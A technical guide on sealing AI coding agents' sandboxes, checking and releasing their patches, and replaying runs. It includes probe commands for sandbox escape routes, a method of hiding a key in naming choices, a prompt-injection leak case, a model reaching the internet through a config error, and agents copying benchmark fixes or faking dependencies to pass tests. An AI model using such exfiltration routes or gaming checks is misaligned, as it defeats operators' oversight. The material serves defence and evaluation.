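curl -m 5 http://203.0.113.10/run-0412
getent hosts run-0412.seal.example.com
curl -m 5 http://169.254.169.254/
curl -m 5 http://host.docker.internal:8080/
pip download --no-deps six
```

The first command uses any proxy configured in the sandbox, and the second ignores it. The third contacts the test server by its numeric address, so it can succeed even when name lookups fail. The fourth only looks up a name. A lookup can carry data even if no connection follows, as in the DNS case described in *Tracekit Box*, so the operator should check the domain's name-server log for the run number.

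The next two commands check whether the sandbox can reach local services. The first requests 169.254.169.254, where many cloud machines offer their own credentials. The second requests port 8080 on the host, where the operator has started a test service. The last command requests `six`, a small public package. If the download succeeds and the bundle doesn't contain `six`, the sandbox has a live source of packages.

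The operator should first run the test commands with the network open, using addresses that are reachable. Otherwise a failure in the sealed run may mean only that `curl` isn't installed. An exit code can also mislead, because a filter may answer a blocked request with its own error page, which `curl` will count as a success. A more reliable test has the server return a known word, then checks that the word is missing from any reply in the sealed run and that the server logged no requests from it.

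A shell test doesn't cover the whole harness. The `codex sandbox` command runs a single command under Codex's limits but doesn't test web search or tool servers, so the operator needs to repeat the test through each tool and hook. The best way to check for provider-run search is to read the model proxy's stored requests, which show whether the harness offered the model a search tool. Asking the agent to find a page published that morning could expose live search but miss a cached index.

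The tests should also check that the model proxy refuses file uploads and discards any key that isn't the operator's. To check for leftover files, one run should leave a marker file in every folder it can write to, and the next run should find none of them.

Every test attempt that reaches the network filter should appear in the filter's log as blocked. Codex can export these allow and deny events. During real work, a blocked attempt may mean the bundle lacks a package or the agent has read a prompt injection, so someone should investigate. An unexpected successful connection should end the run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* describes a similar rule at OpenAI, which automatically pauses work if a research model reaches the internet. OpenAI also stops its frontier research models' output if the control system becomes unavailable.

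The operator has to repeat the tests after every configuration change. OpenAI had been strengthening its defences since July 2026, but a research model still used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. A relevant change may not look like a network change. For example, storing a network secret in a Claude Code cloud environment also lets the agent reach the site that uses it. Since the test commands usually take under a minute, the simplest policy is to run them before every job and refuse to start the agent if any of them gets through.

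These tests cover only the routes the operator thought of. To look for others, the operator can put an agent in a sandbox that contains nothing private and ask it to reach the test server. If the agent succeeds, the seal has a hole, but a failure is weaker evidence that the seal works, because another model or a longer attempt might succeed.

### Undeclared files inside the sandbox

A sandbox can pass every network test and still contain inputs that nobody declared. The vulnerability study left out tools for building the target programs, so that agents would have to send their attempts to the execution server. But the files for one task included a finished build. In 27 of the 36 runs on that task, the agents ran that build to get feedback that was meant to come only from the server.

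Undeclared inputs are common even in projects that use Bazel, whose purpose is to prevent them. For *On Build Hermeticity in Bazel-based Build Systems* (2024), Zheng, Adams and Hassan built 70 open-source projects and recorded 150 million file operations with the tracing program `strace`. They checked whether each package the builds used came from Bazel or from the host machine. None of the projects was fully hermetic, and 2,439 of the 11,325 packages (22%) came from the host.

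The problem was worst among the tools that the builds ran, where 679 of 733 came from the host. Many were everyday utilities such as `tar` and `grep`, which developers tend to overlook. A managed tool could also call an unmanaged one. In one project, Bazel's copy of the build tool CMake ran the host's copy of Make.

Defaults seem to explain much of this. Bazel's official Python rules use the host's Python by default, and only one of 13 projects changed that. The official Go rules use a managed version of Go by default, and only one of 24 projects switched to the host's version. An operator who sets up sandboxes for other teams should therefore make the sealed configuration the default.

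For an agent run, a system image identified by hash would cover most of these host packages, because everything in the image is a declared input. Hosted products give the operator less control, and Anthropic, for example, doesn't yet allow users to replace its base image. Zheng and colleagues found that GitHub had updated the projects' main host libraries on its standard build machines a median of 9 or 11 times in three years, depending on the Ubuntu version. A team that relies on a hosted image like this may get different tools next month without changing anything.

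Operators can use the same tracing method on a pilot run. `strace -f` records the files opened by the harness and by every process it starts, and can also record network connections. Tracing slows the run, so it makes sense to repeat the trace only when the image or the harness changes. From the trace, the operator removes failed calls, then any files that belong to the bundle or the system image or that the run created. Whatever remains is an undeclared input, which the operator should add to the list or delete from the sandbox.

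## Checking and releasing the agent's changes

Even a perfectly sealed run deliberately lets one thing out, the change the agent hands over at the end. That change can leak anything the agent read during the run, and anything the agent wrote in it may later run on machines with network access.

### How much a change can carry

A 10-kilobyte change can carry 80,000 bits, enough for 312 raw 256-bit encryption keys. Written in hexadecimal, one key takes 64 characters, so it fits on one line and looks like the hashes in lockfiles and test data. *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, part of GitHub's manual for GitHub Agentic Workflows, lists a default size limit of 1,024 KB, which has room for 32,768 raw keys.

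A scanner can find a key that the agent copied by accident. GitHub masks secrets that the operator has registered and searches the output for strings that look like credentials. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) rates that search as only moderately effective because it misses new formats. GitHub is also adding a classifier to its push protection, which stops people from committing secrets. *Secret scanning on demand for developers and agents* says the classifier looks at how the surrounding code uses a possible secret, so it doesn't depend on a known format.

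None of this stops an agent that is following an attacker's instructions, because the agent doesn't have to write the key in a recognisable form. Suppose a change contains 256 places where either of two choices would do, such as naming a variable `count` or `total`. Those choices can spell out the whole key without a single odd-looking line. In general, if the release checks would accept any of N different changes, the choice among them can carry up to

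log₂ N bits

The checks would have to accept fewer than 2^256 versions of the change to leave no room for a 256-bit key. An automatic formatter lowers this number by fixing the spacing and the order of imports, but names, comments and code structure can still vary. An attacker would rarely need to hide a key in these variations, since simply re-encoding it defeats many pattern searches.

Secrets must therefore be kept out of the run. The agent can't leak a key that isn't in the bundle, however it encodes its output. A scan is still worth running because it takes very little time, but a hit means the preparation phase failed. The operator should revoke the key and find out how it got into the bundle, not just delete the line.

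The source code can't be left out in the same way, so the operator has to control who sees the output. Everyone who can read it should already be allowed to read every input. If R(x) is the set of people who may read x, the rule for an output Y and inputs I₁, I₂ and so on is

R(Y) ⊆ R(I₁) ∩ R(I₂) ∩ …

A patch can return to the private repository it came from under the rule, as long as the bundle held nothing more restricted than that repository. Posting a comment on a public page breaks the rule if the bundle held any private code. GitHub Next describes secrecy labels that could automate the comparison by recording which private repository each piece of data came from.

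People break this rule even when no attacker is involved. Glow's *PixelLeak*, from September 2026, reports that more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations were public on GitHub. Developers had asked coding agents to attach screenshots of their changes for reviewers, and many agents posted them publicly. A scanner that reads only text would have missed the images.

Broad read access makes such a leak worse. Levi's *GitLost* reported in July 2026 that Noma Security had used a public issue to manipulate a GitHub Agentic Workflows agent that had access to a private repository. The agent published a file from that repository in a public comment. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, GitHub did not respond to The Register's questions and had not added the documentation warning that Noma proposed. Noma attacked only its own repositories. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured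 GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes the leak largely to the workflow's excessive permissions. By October, GitHub's specification restricted moving private data into public repositories and logs by default. Operators can switch this restriction off, and they can also limit the agent's GitHub tools to the current repository.

### Holding back the agent's writes

GitHub Agentic Workflows, which GitHub (2026) opened for public preview in June, has the best-documented release phase among current products. Its "safe outputs" system is based on never giving the agent permission to write to GitHub.

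The agent's access token is read-only. To open an issue or propose a code change, the agent calls a tool. A small server then checks that the request has the right fields and adds it as a line to a file. The agent gets a success message, although nothing on GitHub has changed. If a later request has to mention an issue that doesn't exist yet, the agent gives the issue a temporary name, which GitHub's software later replaces with the real number.

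Once the agent exits, a separate job downloads the file from GitHub's storage. GitHub forbids passing requests through a shared folder or a network connection, so the agent never has a live channel to the job that can write. That job checks the structure of each request, counts the requests of each type, cleans their text, filters links, confirms the target repository and fills in the temporary names. It changes things on GitHub only after these steps, and it should hold only the permissions its task needs, so that a job that creates issues, for instance, can't push code.

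The operator chooses which types of write to allow and how many of each. The default for pull requests is one per run. If an agent asks to create five issues when the limit is three, the job rejects all five. An agent that exceeds its limit has probably misunderstood the task or followed someone else's instructions, and creating the first three issues would hide the problem.

The cleaning step includes redacting secrets and stripping control characters, according to GitHub Next's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The link filter guards against links that send private data to a site's owner when a reader clicks them. In the October specification, this filter does nothing until the operator lists the permitted domains.

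GitHub can also have a model check the requests and the code before release. GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes how this model looks for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious patches, and how finding any of them blocks every write. The model can catch problems that fixed rules can't describe. But an attacker may have written some of the text it reads and can try to mislead it too, which is more likely to work if the agent used the same model and was already misled by that text. It makes sense to use this check in addition to the fixed ones.

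An agent can always report missing data or a missing tool as its outcome, so it can end the run honestly when the bundle is incomplete. The operator can also turn on a preview mode, in which the job lists the actions it would have taken without taking them. This mode is good for the first week of a new type of task.

These controls limit the damage an agent can do but do not ensure that its work is good. GitHub acknowledges that an agent can still produce plausible but inappropriate content within its limits, so the operator needs further checks for code.

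### From the sandbox to a patch

GitHub exports the agent's commits as a patch, a text file that lists the lines to add and remove. The separate job applies this patch to the latest version of the target branch and opens a pull request. The pull request is a draft unless the operator decides otherwise, and the agent can't override the operator's choice.

Colleagues may have changed the branch while the agent was working. If their edits conflict with the agent's, GitHub bases the pull request on the older commit and leaves the conflict for a person to resolve. A merge without conflicts can be more dangerous, because Git gives no warning if the merged program is broken. For example, a colleague might rename a function during the run while the agent adds a call to the old name in a different file. The sandbox tests ran on the code before the merge, so the operator has to run the release checks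 on the merged version.

Without GitHub's product, an operator can build a similar release phase with a short script that collects one patch from the stopped sandbox. The operator should export a reviewed diff rather than the working directory, because tools outside the sandbox may execute files that the agent wrote.

### Which files the change may touch

The simplest check on a patch compares the paths it touches with a list. In GitHub's system, the `allowed-files` setting limits changes to paths such as `src/**`, and the system refuses the whole patch if any file is outside the list. A second list covers protected files, which need the operator's explicit permission even if they match the first list. By default, the system blocks changes to protected files, but the operator can have it turn them into an issue for a person to examine instead.

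Some kinds of file need special treatment because they affect much more than the feature the agent was working on.

| Files | What a bad edit can do | Suggested treatment | Covered by GitHub's default list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build scripts and package manifests | Run code on every machine that builds the project | Refuse unless the task requires it | Many, including `package.json` and `build.gradle`, but not a `Makefile` |
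| Lockfiles | Install a different package | Regenerate from approved versions and compare | Common ones for JavaScript, Python, Ruby and Go, but not Rust's |
| Tests and test settings | Let faulty code pass | Test with the original files, then review the edits separately | Some settings files, no test files |
| Automation settings | Run code with the repository's credentials | Always require a person | Yes, everything in `.github/` |
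| Agent instruction files | Misdirect later runs | Always require a person | Yes, including `AGENTS.md` |

The gaps in the last column matter because an operator may assume that a default list is complete. A Rust project that relies on such a list would let an agent change the project's dependencies.

GitHub also offers an `excluded-files` setting that removes matching files from the patch and exempts them from both path checks. This is convenient for keeping generated files out of a pull request. But if the setting drops the agent's edit to a lockfile, the released change will run with different packages from the ones the agent tested.

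A path check doesn't examine the contents of permitted files. An ordinary source file can open a network connection or delete data as easily as a build script can. File names can also be misleading, because a patch may add a symbolic link, a small file that redirects to another location. Routine tasks rarely need new links or nested repositories, so the operator can reject them.

### A fresh build and untouched tests

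The next check is to build the merged code on a clean machine, with the network off and packages from the input bundle. This exposes changes that worked only because of something left in the agent's sandbox, such as a generated file missing from the patch. Building and testing execute code the agent wrote, so the clean machine needs the same seal as the original run and should hold no credentials.

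Because this build is sealed, it can also expose code that tries to leak data. If a misled agent has added a line like the earlier one that leaks the latest commit, the tests still pass, but the sandbox logs the blocked connection. The operator can run the same tests on the original code, compare the two logs, and reject a change that causes a new connection attempt. This won't catch code that tries to connect only after a certain date or only when it finds a valuable password.

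After applying the patch, the release program should restore the test files and settings from the original commit. Restoring only the `tests` folder may not be enough. For example, Python's pytest also loads `conftest.py` files, which can change how tests run and may be elsewhere in the project. The program should also compare the number of tests that ran before and after the change, because a successful exit code means little if the number fell from 412 to 12.

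Some tasks are supposed to change what the tests expect. For these, the operator can list in advance which tests may fail, and a person can compare the agent's new versions of those tests with the task.

Tests have two weaknesses even when the agent hasn't changed them. First, the agent could read them, so it may have written code that handles only the tested cases, a common failure in *GameLogicBench*. Keeping a few tests out of the bundle makes this much harder. Second, tests cover only what somebody thought to check, and some upgrades pass them all and still fail in use.

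### Human review

A human reviewer can notice that a change does something nobody asked for. The three kinds of automatic check should run first so that the reviewer doesn't waste time reading a patch that doesn't build.

The value of the review depends on the size of the patch. At about 40 characters a line, a 10-kilobyte change is 250 lines, which a colleague can read properly in one sitting. GitHub's default limits of 100 files and 1,024 KB would allow about 26,000 lines, which nobody will read carefully. Operators should set a much lower limit for routine tasks. If last month's version bumps each touched three files and today's touches 40, that's already a reason to investigate.

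Reviewers will miss a key hidden in the choice of variable names. They may also accept a well-explained mistake. For example, a hostile bug report might ask for expired passwords to work, and the agent might submit a patch that does what was asked, with a tidy test and a clear description. The reviewer then has to ask whether the request itself was sensible, and is more likely to do so if the pull request shows where the request came from.

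The review should cover one exact patch. If the release program records the hash of the patch the reviewer saw and refuses to apply any other, nobody can swap in a later version after approval.

### When the change runs outside

The sealed run's guarantees end when somebody builds or runs the change with network access and credentials, which can happen well before the merge. Many projects automatically build and test every proposed change on machines that also hold deployment keys. A developer who downloads the draft to try it runs the agent's code on a laptop that holds passwords, so it's wise to read the diff in a browser first.

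GitHub doesn't run these automatic tests on pull requests from Agentic Workflows unless the operator configures it to. Operators will usually want the tests, and the safe way to run them is without secrets or network access until a person has approved the patch.

GitHub has recently restricted other dangerous kinds of automation. Since 2 December 2026, it has by default blocked `pull_request_target` events in public repositories. These events can start a workflow with the repository's credentials when an outsider proposes a change, which is dangerous if the workflow runs the outsider's code. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026) describes another measure, from July, that holds suspicious workflow runs until someone with write access approves them. Both measures apply only to public repositories, so a company that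 runs agents on private code has to set its own rules. Automation often gives more access to internal branches than to outsiders' branches, and an agent working inside the company's repository may get that extra access.

After the merge, the usual precautions for new software apply, such as releasing to a few users first and giving the program only the credentials it needs. If something goes wrong, the hermetic run lets the operator trace a bad change to the inputs behind it, provided nobody has altered the record of the run.

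### Signed run records

Agentic Workflows normally adds a footer to whatever it creates, with a link to the run. The footer helps a colleague find the logs, but it's ordinary text and operators can turn it off. GitHub also signs the agent's commits by default. A valid signature shows that a commit hasn't changed since GitHub signed it, but doesn't show what the agent had read.

A signed run record covers more. After the checks, the release program writes down the hashes of the inputs, the environment and the patch, then signs the record with a private key. For the Python project used as an example earlier, it might look like this:

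```
inputs        list of declared inputs, sha256:5d20c9...
environment   system image and sandbox settings, sha256:a413fe...
seal test     passed 2026-12-03 09:58 UTC
model         provider's version name and settings
base commit   4f1c92...
patch         sha256:e8417b...
checks        paths, offline build, 412 tests
approved by   a named maintainer
signature     made with the release service's key
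```

Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the key's holder signed this record and that nobody has edited it since. If they have the patch or the input bundle, they can also compute its hash and check that it matches the one in the record. The operator therefore can't swap in a cleaner bundle after an incident without producing a new record. A customer can check the signed list of inputs to see whether an agent had access to their data, but someone has to show them the list, since a hash doesn't reveal it.

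A signed record can still be false. If the sandbox had a hole or contained an undeclared file, the release program would sign an incomplete list without any error. Code with a valid signature can also be unsafe, as the AsyncAPI attack showed. The provider's version name for a hosted model is an unverified claim, and so is the time in the record, unless an independent service recorded it.

How far an outsider can trust the record depends mostly on who holds the signing key. The agent must never be able to reach it, or a misled agent could sign a false record. If the operator holds the key, the outsider has to trust the operator not to sign an invented record. If the service that hosts the run holds it, the operator can't forge a record alone, but the outsider has to trust the service. Someone who doubts the record of a reproducible build can repeat the build and compare the files. Repeating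 an agent's run is a weaker test, because the second run may well produce a different patch even if the record is accurate.

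## Repeating a run and comparing results

Before repeating a run to check it, an operator has to decide what to repeat, because "reproducible" can mean that the environment can be rebuilt, that a recorded run can be replayed, or that a fresh run gives the same output. Sealing lets the operator rebuild the environment and makes replay much easier, but it doesn't make fresh runs produce the same output.

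| What the operator repeats | What it requires | Does sealing provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| The environment: the same files, packages and tools | The input bundle, including the system image | Yes |
| The recorded run: the same tool calls, with stored model responses | The bundle and a log of every response | Yes, if the operator keeps the log |
| The output: a fresh run that ends in the same patch | A model that always gives the same answer, plus a fixed clock, seeds and test order | No, only the same distribution of patches |

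### Why a model's answers vary at temperature zero

A setting called temperature controls how randomly the server picks each word fragment from the model's predicted distribution. At temperature zero the server always takes the most probable fragment, so the same prompt should always get the same answer, but in practice the answers often differ.

The variation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A model adds up long lists of numbers to compute each probability. If two fragments have nearly equal probabilities, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from different text.

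The order changes because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch and splits up the sums differently for different batch sizes. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Another common explanation is that the many cores of a graphics chip finish their work in an unpredictable sequence. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, argues that this explanation is mostly wrong, because repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same chip gives identical bits every time.

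Strictly speaking, a hosted model therefore never satisfies the inward half of the definition, since other customers' traffic is part of the outside world W. For most purposes the operator can treat that traffic as one more source of randomness, because it affects only the rounding and doesn't bring in any text.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open-weight Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab switched to routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

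The fix made the server slower. In a separate test with a smaller model on one graphics chip, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the default settings of vLLM, a program for serving models. The deterministic version took 55 seconds at first and 42 after the lab improved one routine, about 60% longer than with the default settings.

### Deterministic inference in 2026

vLLM and a similar program, SGLang, now both include deterministic modes, but these don't work equally well for every model. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared the raw scores that a model gives to possible next fragments, bit for bit, while they varied the batch size, the way the server divided up the prompt, and its reuse of earlier computations. With a Llama model, vLLM's deterministic mode matched in all 784 comparisons. With a Gemma model, every deterministic configuration of both programs produced mismatches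 in each type of test. This is a stricter test than most operators need, because a tiny difference in scores usually leaves the chosen fragment unchanged. Still, an operator who relies on such a mode should test it with their own model.

Qin and colleagues also built a server, whose outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's deterministic mode, though in simulated agent sessions it was slower than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang. They proved that its answers don't depend on batching, but only for a fixed model and configuration. An operator who wants the same answers next year has to keep the same hardware type and compiler version.

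Reduced throughput is a bigger obstacle for hosted models. *LLM-42* (2026) found that adding a single deterministic request to a shared batch cut the batch's throughput by 56%, because every request then had to use slower routines. In January it described deterministic inference as largely confined to debugging and verification. *CoRun* (2026) proposes to reduce the slowdown by padding batches to standard sizes, so that the server can keep most of its faster routines.

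Running a local model is a simpler option. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that a local model with a fixed seed repeated its answers exactly when it handled one request at a time. Handling requests this way wastes much of the hardware's capacity, but that may be acceptable for a single agent that works overnight.

Setting the temperature to zero to make runs repeatable can fail to do so, and it can also lower an agent's solve rate. *Causal Agent Replay* notes that some frontier models may not accept the setting. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that temperature zero never reduced the variation between repeated evaluations. One model, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature zero in the same harness.

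### How small differences grow over a run

An agent may call its model hundreds of times, and each call is another chance for two runs to separate. Let s be the probability that two runs get the same response to a call, given that everything before it matched. The probability that they are still identical after k calls is

s^k

Two Feynman answers picked at random agree at the point where the answers split with probability 0.992² + 0.008², or about 0.984. If every call contained one such split and no others, two runs would match 45% of the time after 50 calls and 4% after 200. These estimates are optimistic for long responses. Fewer than 8% of pairs of complete Feynman answers can match, since no version appeared more than 78 times in 1,000.

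Many of these differences are harmless, as when an agent words its plan differently but makes the same edit. But if it opens a different file first, it may end up with a different solution. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tested agents that operate business software and found the most variation on tasks involving several applications, where the agent had more decisions to make.

The differences also change whether the work passes. *WatchPoint* (2026) ran a web-development agent twice with the same configuration at temperature zero, and 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) switched between pass and fail. On one project, the agent solved 30% of the tasks in one run and none in the other.

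Operators should therefore compare pass rates over several runs, not individual patches, but small samples can still mislead. Suppose a task passed ten times out of ten in June and six times out of ten in December. If nothing had changed, all four failures would fall in the same month's runs about 9% of the time, so this result alone doesn't show that the agent got worse.

Single runs also can't show what caused a difference. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three open-weight models in three harnesses, once each, on 642 coding tasks. The task accounted for 32% of the variation in success, the model for 2.7% and the harness for 0.3%. Nearly all of the other 65% could be chance or particular models doing badly on particular tasks, and only repeated attempts could separate the two.

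### Clocks, seeds, parallel tests and model updates

The model varies between runs, and so do other parts of the setup. The operator can fix some of those other parts in advance and should at least record the rest.

| Source | What can go wrong | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | A test compares today's date with a stored one, or a certificate expires | Give the tests a fixed date and record the real start time |
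| Random seeds | Test data or the order of a Python set changes | Set every seed, including `PYTHONHASHSEED`, and record them |
| Parallel tests | Two tests use the same file, and the result depends on which finishes first | Fix the test order and the number of workers |
| Time limit | A slow server leaves the agent fewer steps | Limit steps instead of minutes, and record the duration |
| Silent model update | The same version name gives different answers | Record the date and regularly rerun a fixed set of tasks |

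Dan and colleagues found several of these faults while repairing their benchmark. On some machines, a tool that runs Python tests in parallel started up to 128 workers for small test files and crashed with the message "no tests ran". They capped the number of workers at four. A subtler fault came from the compiled copies that Python keeps of source files. Python normally checks a source file's size and modification time to decide whether its compiled copy is current. Some agents had set their edits aside with `git stash` and then restored them, which left both values unchanged, so the grading program tested the old code. Deleting the compiled copies before each test fixed this.

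Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the 50-minute time limit in 78 of its 642 runs. It had already written a passing patch in 65 of them, but some of the other 13 might have passed on a faster server.

Setting a seed for a hosted model helps less than setting one for a test. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) warns that a seed doesn't guarantee that a remote service will repeat its answer. It also advises recording both the settings the operator requested and the settings sent to the provider, since the two can differ.

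An unannounced model update is the hardest change to detect, because the operator can't hash a hosted model. The operator can keep about 20 sealed tasks that the current model always solves and run them every week. Because the bundle stays the same, several new failures in one week would suggest that the model changed. Dan and colleagues recommend their own benchmark for a similar purpose, because recent systems solve nearly all of it and any failure is worth investigating.

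### Record and replay

Record and replay avoids the model's randomness by not calling the model again. During the original run, the harness logs each model response and tool result. To replay the run, it reads the model's responses from the log and carries out the tool calls in a rebuilt sandbox. For example, if the model originally asked to edit line 40 and run the tests, the harness does both again and compares the results with the stored ones.

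Sealing makes repeating a run much simpler. In an open run, the log has to capture every web page, search result and package download as well as the model's responses. In a sealed run, the bundle holds the files and the model proxy already keeps a copy of every response. The log contains whatever private code the agent sent to the model, so it needs the same protection as the bundle.

Replay can help an investigator find out how a bad change came about. Suppose a released patch contains a line that posts the latest commit to an attacker's server. The investigator can replay the run one step at a time and may find that the line first appeared at step 14, right after the agent read the bug report. If the replayed patch has the same hash as the released one, the stored responses and the bundle were enough to produce it, without any undeclared file. Replay can't prove that the provider's model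 wrote those responses, because someone could have edited the log before the operator signed the run record.

It also cannot prove that the bug report caused the line. To show that, the investigator has to delete the suspicious sentence, restore the sandbox to its state before step 14, and let the model continue live. *Causal Agent Replay* uses this kind of intervention. Because a live model's output varies, the investigator needs several runs with the sentence and several without it.

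The stored responses can't be reused once an input changes. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that files each response under a hash of the whole request, including the instructions, messages, model name and tool definitions. Every request in an agent's loop normally contains the conversation so far, so if one word of the bug report changes, the first request that includes it and every later one will have a new hash that doesn't match the log. Even a test summary that reads "412 passed in 8.47s" instead of "412 passed in 8.31s" breaks the match.

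A looser system could return the stored responses in order without checking the requests. The replay would then continue after a real change, but the responses would refer to files and errors that no longer exist. *Replayable Financial Agents* calls for an explicit rule for calls that don't match. For an investigation, the safest rule is to stop at the first difference that isn't on a short list of harmless ones, such as test durations.

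Products also use "replay" for weaker features. *NovaFabric* (2026) lists five modes in its recorder for agents. The "exact" mode only reports whether the environment was locked and every model call had a seed; it doesn't rerun anything. The "mocked" mode is the one that reruns the original command, using stored model and tool results.

Replay is also useful for testing changes to the software around the model. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) replays part of a recorded failure from the log and runs the rest live with new code. An operator could use this to check whether a repaired tool would have prevented an earlier incident. In all six recorded failures, the tests caught the faulty code and accepted the harmless changes. But with only six failures and simulated model calls, it is still unclear how well the method handles long runs with real models.

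### Looking up answers in coding benchmarks

Sealing is as useful for comparing agents as for repeating a run. Many coding benchmarks give the agent an open-source project's code from before a real fix and check its patch with the project's later tests. Without sealing, an agent can copy the published fix, as the DeepSeek and Qwen models did in Liu and Han's early runs.

Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes the coding company Cursor's audit of 731 runs on SWE-Bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench Verified. In 63% of its successful runs, Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. After Cursor removed the repository history and restricted the network, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

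The score fell by much less than the amount of copying would suggest, so Opus could apparently solve most of those tasks without the answer. Dan and colleagues saw a similar result with a frontier model that had copied fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of them. An open benchmark can therefore considerably exaggerate a model's ability, but a model that copies an answer may still have been able to write its own.

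Blocking the network doesn't help if the answer is already in the sandbox. In 2025, a report on SWE-bench's GitHub page showed that each of the benchmark's environments presented the code from before the fix but still held later commits, including the fix itself, in its `.git` folder. An agent could read the fix with an ordinary Git command and no network connection.

According to Jain, SWE-bench has since removed commits later than the starting one from its environments, and cleaned them up further in early 2026. Old copies are still in use. Cursor's copies predated the repair, and the agent searched the history for the fix in 9% of the audited Opus runs. SWE-Bench Pro had the same leak, which Dan and colleagues removed in their new version. Anyone who runs such a benchmark should check their copy for these later commits.

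It is hard to tell afterwards how much copying affected older scores. SWE-bench's maintainers (2025) found that an average of 6.7% of submitted patches on SWE-bench Verified contained the reference fix word for word. That figure could understate copying, because an agent can copy a fix and rename a variable, or overstate it, because a one-line bug may have only one natural repair.

Answers can also remain outside the git history. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that agents recovered the missing code from a build folder and from a second source directory. The team then removed build products, duplicate source directories and installed copies of the project, as well as the history. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a weaker fix, which moves the history to a hidden folder in the same container and blocks five GitHub addresses. The center warns that its fixes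 may not be comprehensive. An agent might still find the folder by searching the whole disk, or find the answer on another site.

Even Cursor's stricter setup still allowed access to package registries, which may contain the fixed version of the project being tested. Dan and colleagues allow only a connection to the model while the agent works. They also had to test each patch in a clean container, because some agents that couldn't download a dependency created a fake one in their own sandbox, and the tests then passed there.

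Sealing a run cannot remove what the model learned in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) used one model to question three others about the benchmark's tasks. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both for one task when given only its ID. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, where it had found fewer and milder cases of this recall. But Dan and colleagues report that a later OpenAI audit estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken.

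The repaired version still uses public fixes that are older than the models. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of it in a sealed environment, but that score doesn't measure how much the model remembers. Changing the tests helps in some cases. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) alters the numbers in public test files, so an agent that has memorised the expected outputs gives wrong answers.

A company can avoid most of this by testing agents on bugs it has already fixed in its own private code. The bundle should contain the code from just before each fix, without later commits or built copies, and the operator should keep the tests for the fix outside the bundle. The model is unlikely to have seen the fixes unless the company's code has leaked or the provider has trained on it.

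## Worked example: a dependency update

js-wacz is a small JavaScript tool that packs recordings of websites into a single archive. It finds its input files with a package called glob. When the project moved from glob 8.1.0 to 10.3.3, the new version broke the program, and a person had to repair a few lines of code. Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *Update from Hell*, use this upgrade to explain their benchmark, so the correct repair is public. It is about as easy as an upgrade that needs code changes can be, which makes it a good first job for a sealed run.

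### What broke

According to its manual, Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *js-wacz* accepts a pattern such as `collection/*.warc.gz`. It uses glob to list the matching files, then writes them into the archive.

Dependabot opened the pull request and changed glob's version number in the project's package list and lockfile. But glob 10 no longer has a default export, which a program gets when it imports a package without naming a function. js-wacz relied on that export, so it could not load with the new version.

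A person fixed this in a second commit, which changed `import glob from 'glob'` to `import { globSync } from 'glob'` and `glob.sync(path)` to `globSync(path)`. The test file also used the old call, so it needed the same change.

### Preparing the bundle

For this upgrade, the list of declared inputs might look like this:

```
repository     js-wacz, last commit before the upgrade, no later history
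packages       new lockfile, npm cache with glob 8.1.0 and 10.3.3
cut-off date   one date for all newly added packages
system image   Linux with one fixed release of Node 18
documents      glob 10.3.3 manual, changelog, one-page summary of changes
instructions   task.md
harness        version and hash
model          provider's version name and settings
```

The operator resolves the new version before the agent starts:

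```
npm ci --ignore-scripts --cache ./npm-cache
npm install glob@10.3.3 --package-lock-only --ignore-scripts --before "$CUTOFF"
npm ci --ignore-scripts --cache ./npm-cache
```

The first command stores the old packages. The second writes glob 10.3.3 into the package list and lockfile without installing it, and the third downloads everything in the new lockfile. Keeping both versions lets the agent run the old program for comparison.

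The lockfile is essential here. A later copy of Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *package.json* specifies `^10.3.3`, which allows any later release of version 10. It also lists 12 direct dependencies and three development tools, including a code style checker. All of them depend on further packages that the agent needs offline.

The operator can leave out the signing server. js-wacz can use an outside server to sign an archive, and the tests cover this only if someone supplies the server's address. glob isn't involved in signing, so the run can skip the signing tests. But the bundle should leave out any `.env` file, where a developer may have stored the address and an access token.

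The last document on the list, the summary, takes some thought because only a few of the changes in glob matter to js-wacz. Glob's maintainer rewrote the package between versions 8 and 10 and changed dozens of details.

| Change in glob | Effect on js-wacz | Edit needed |
|---|---|---|
| No default export since version 10 | The program and its tests fail to load | Import `globSync` by name |
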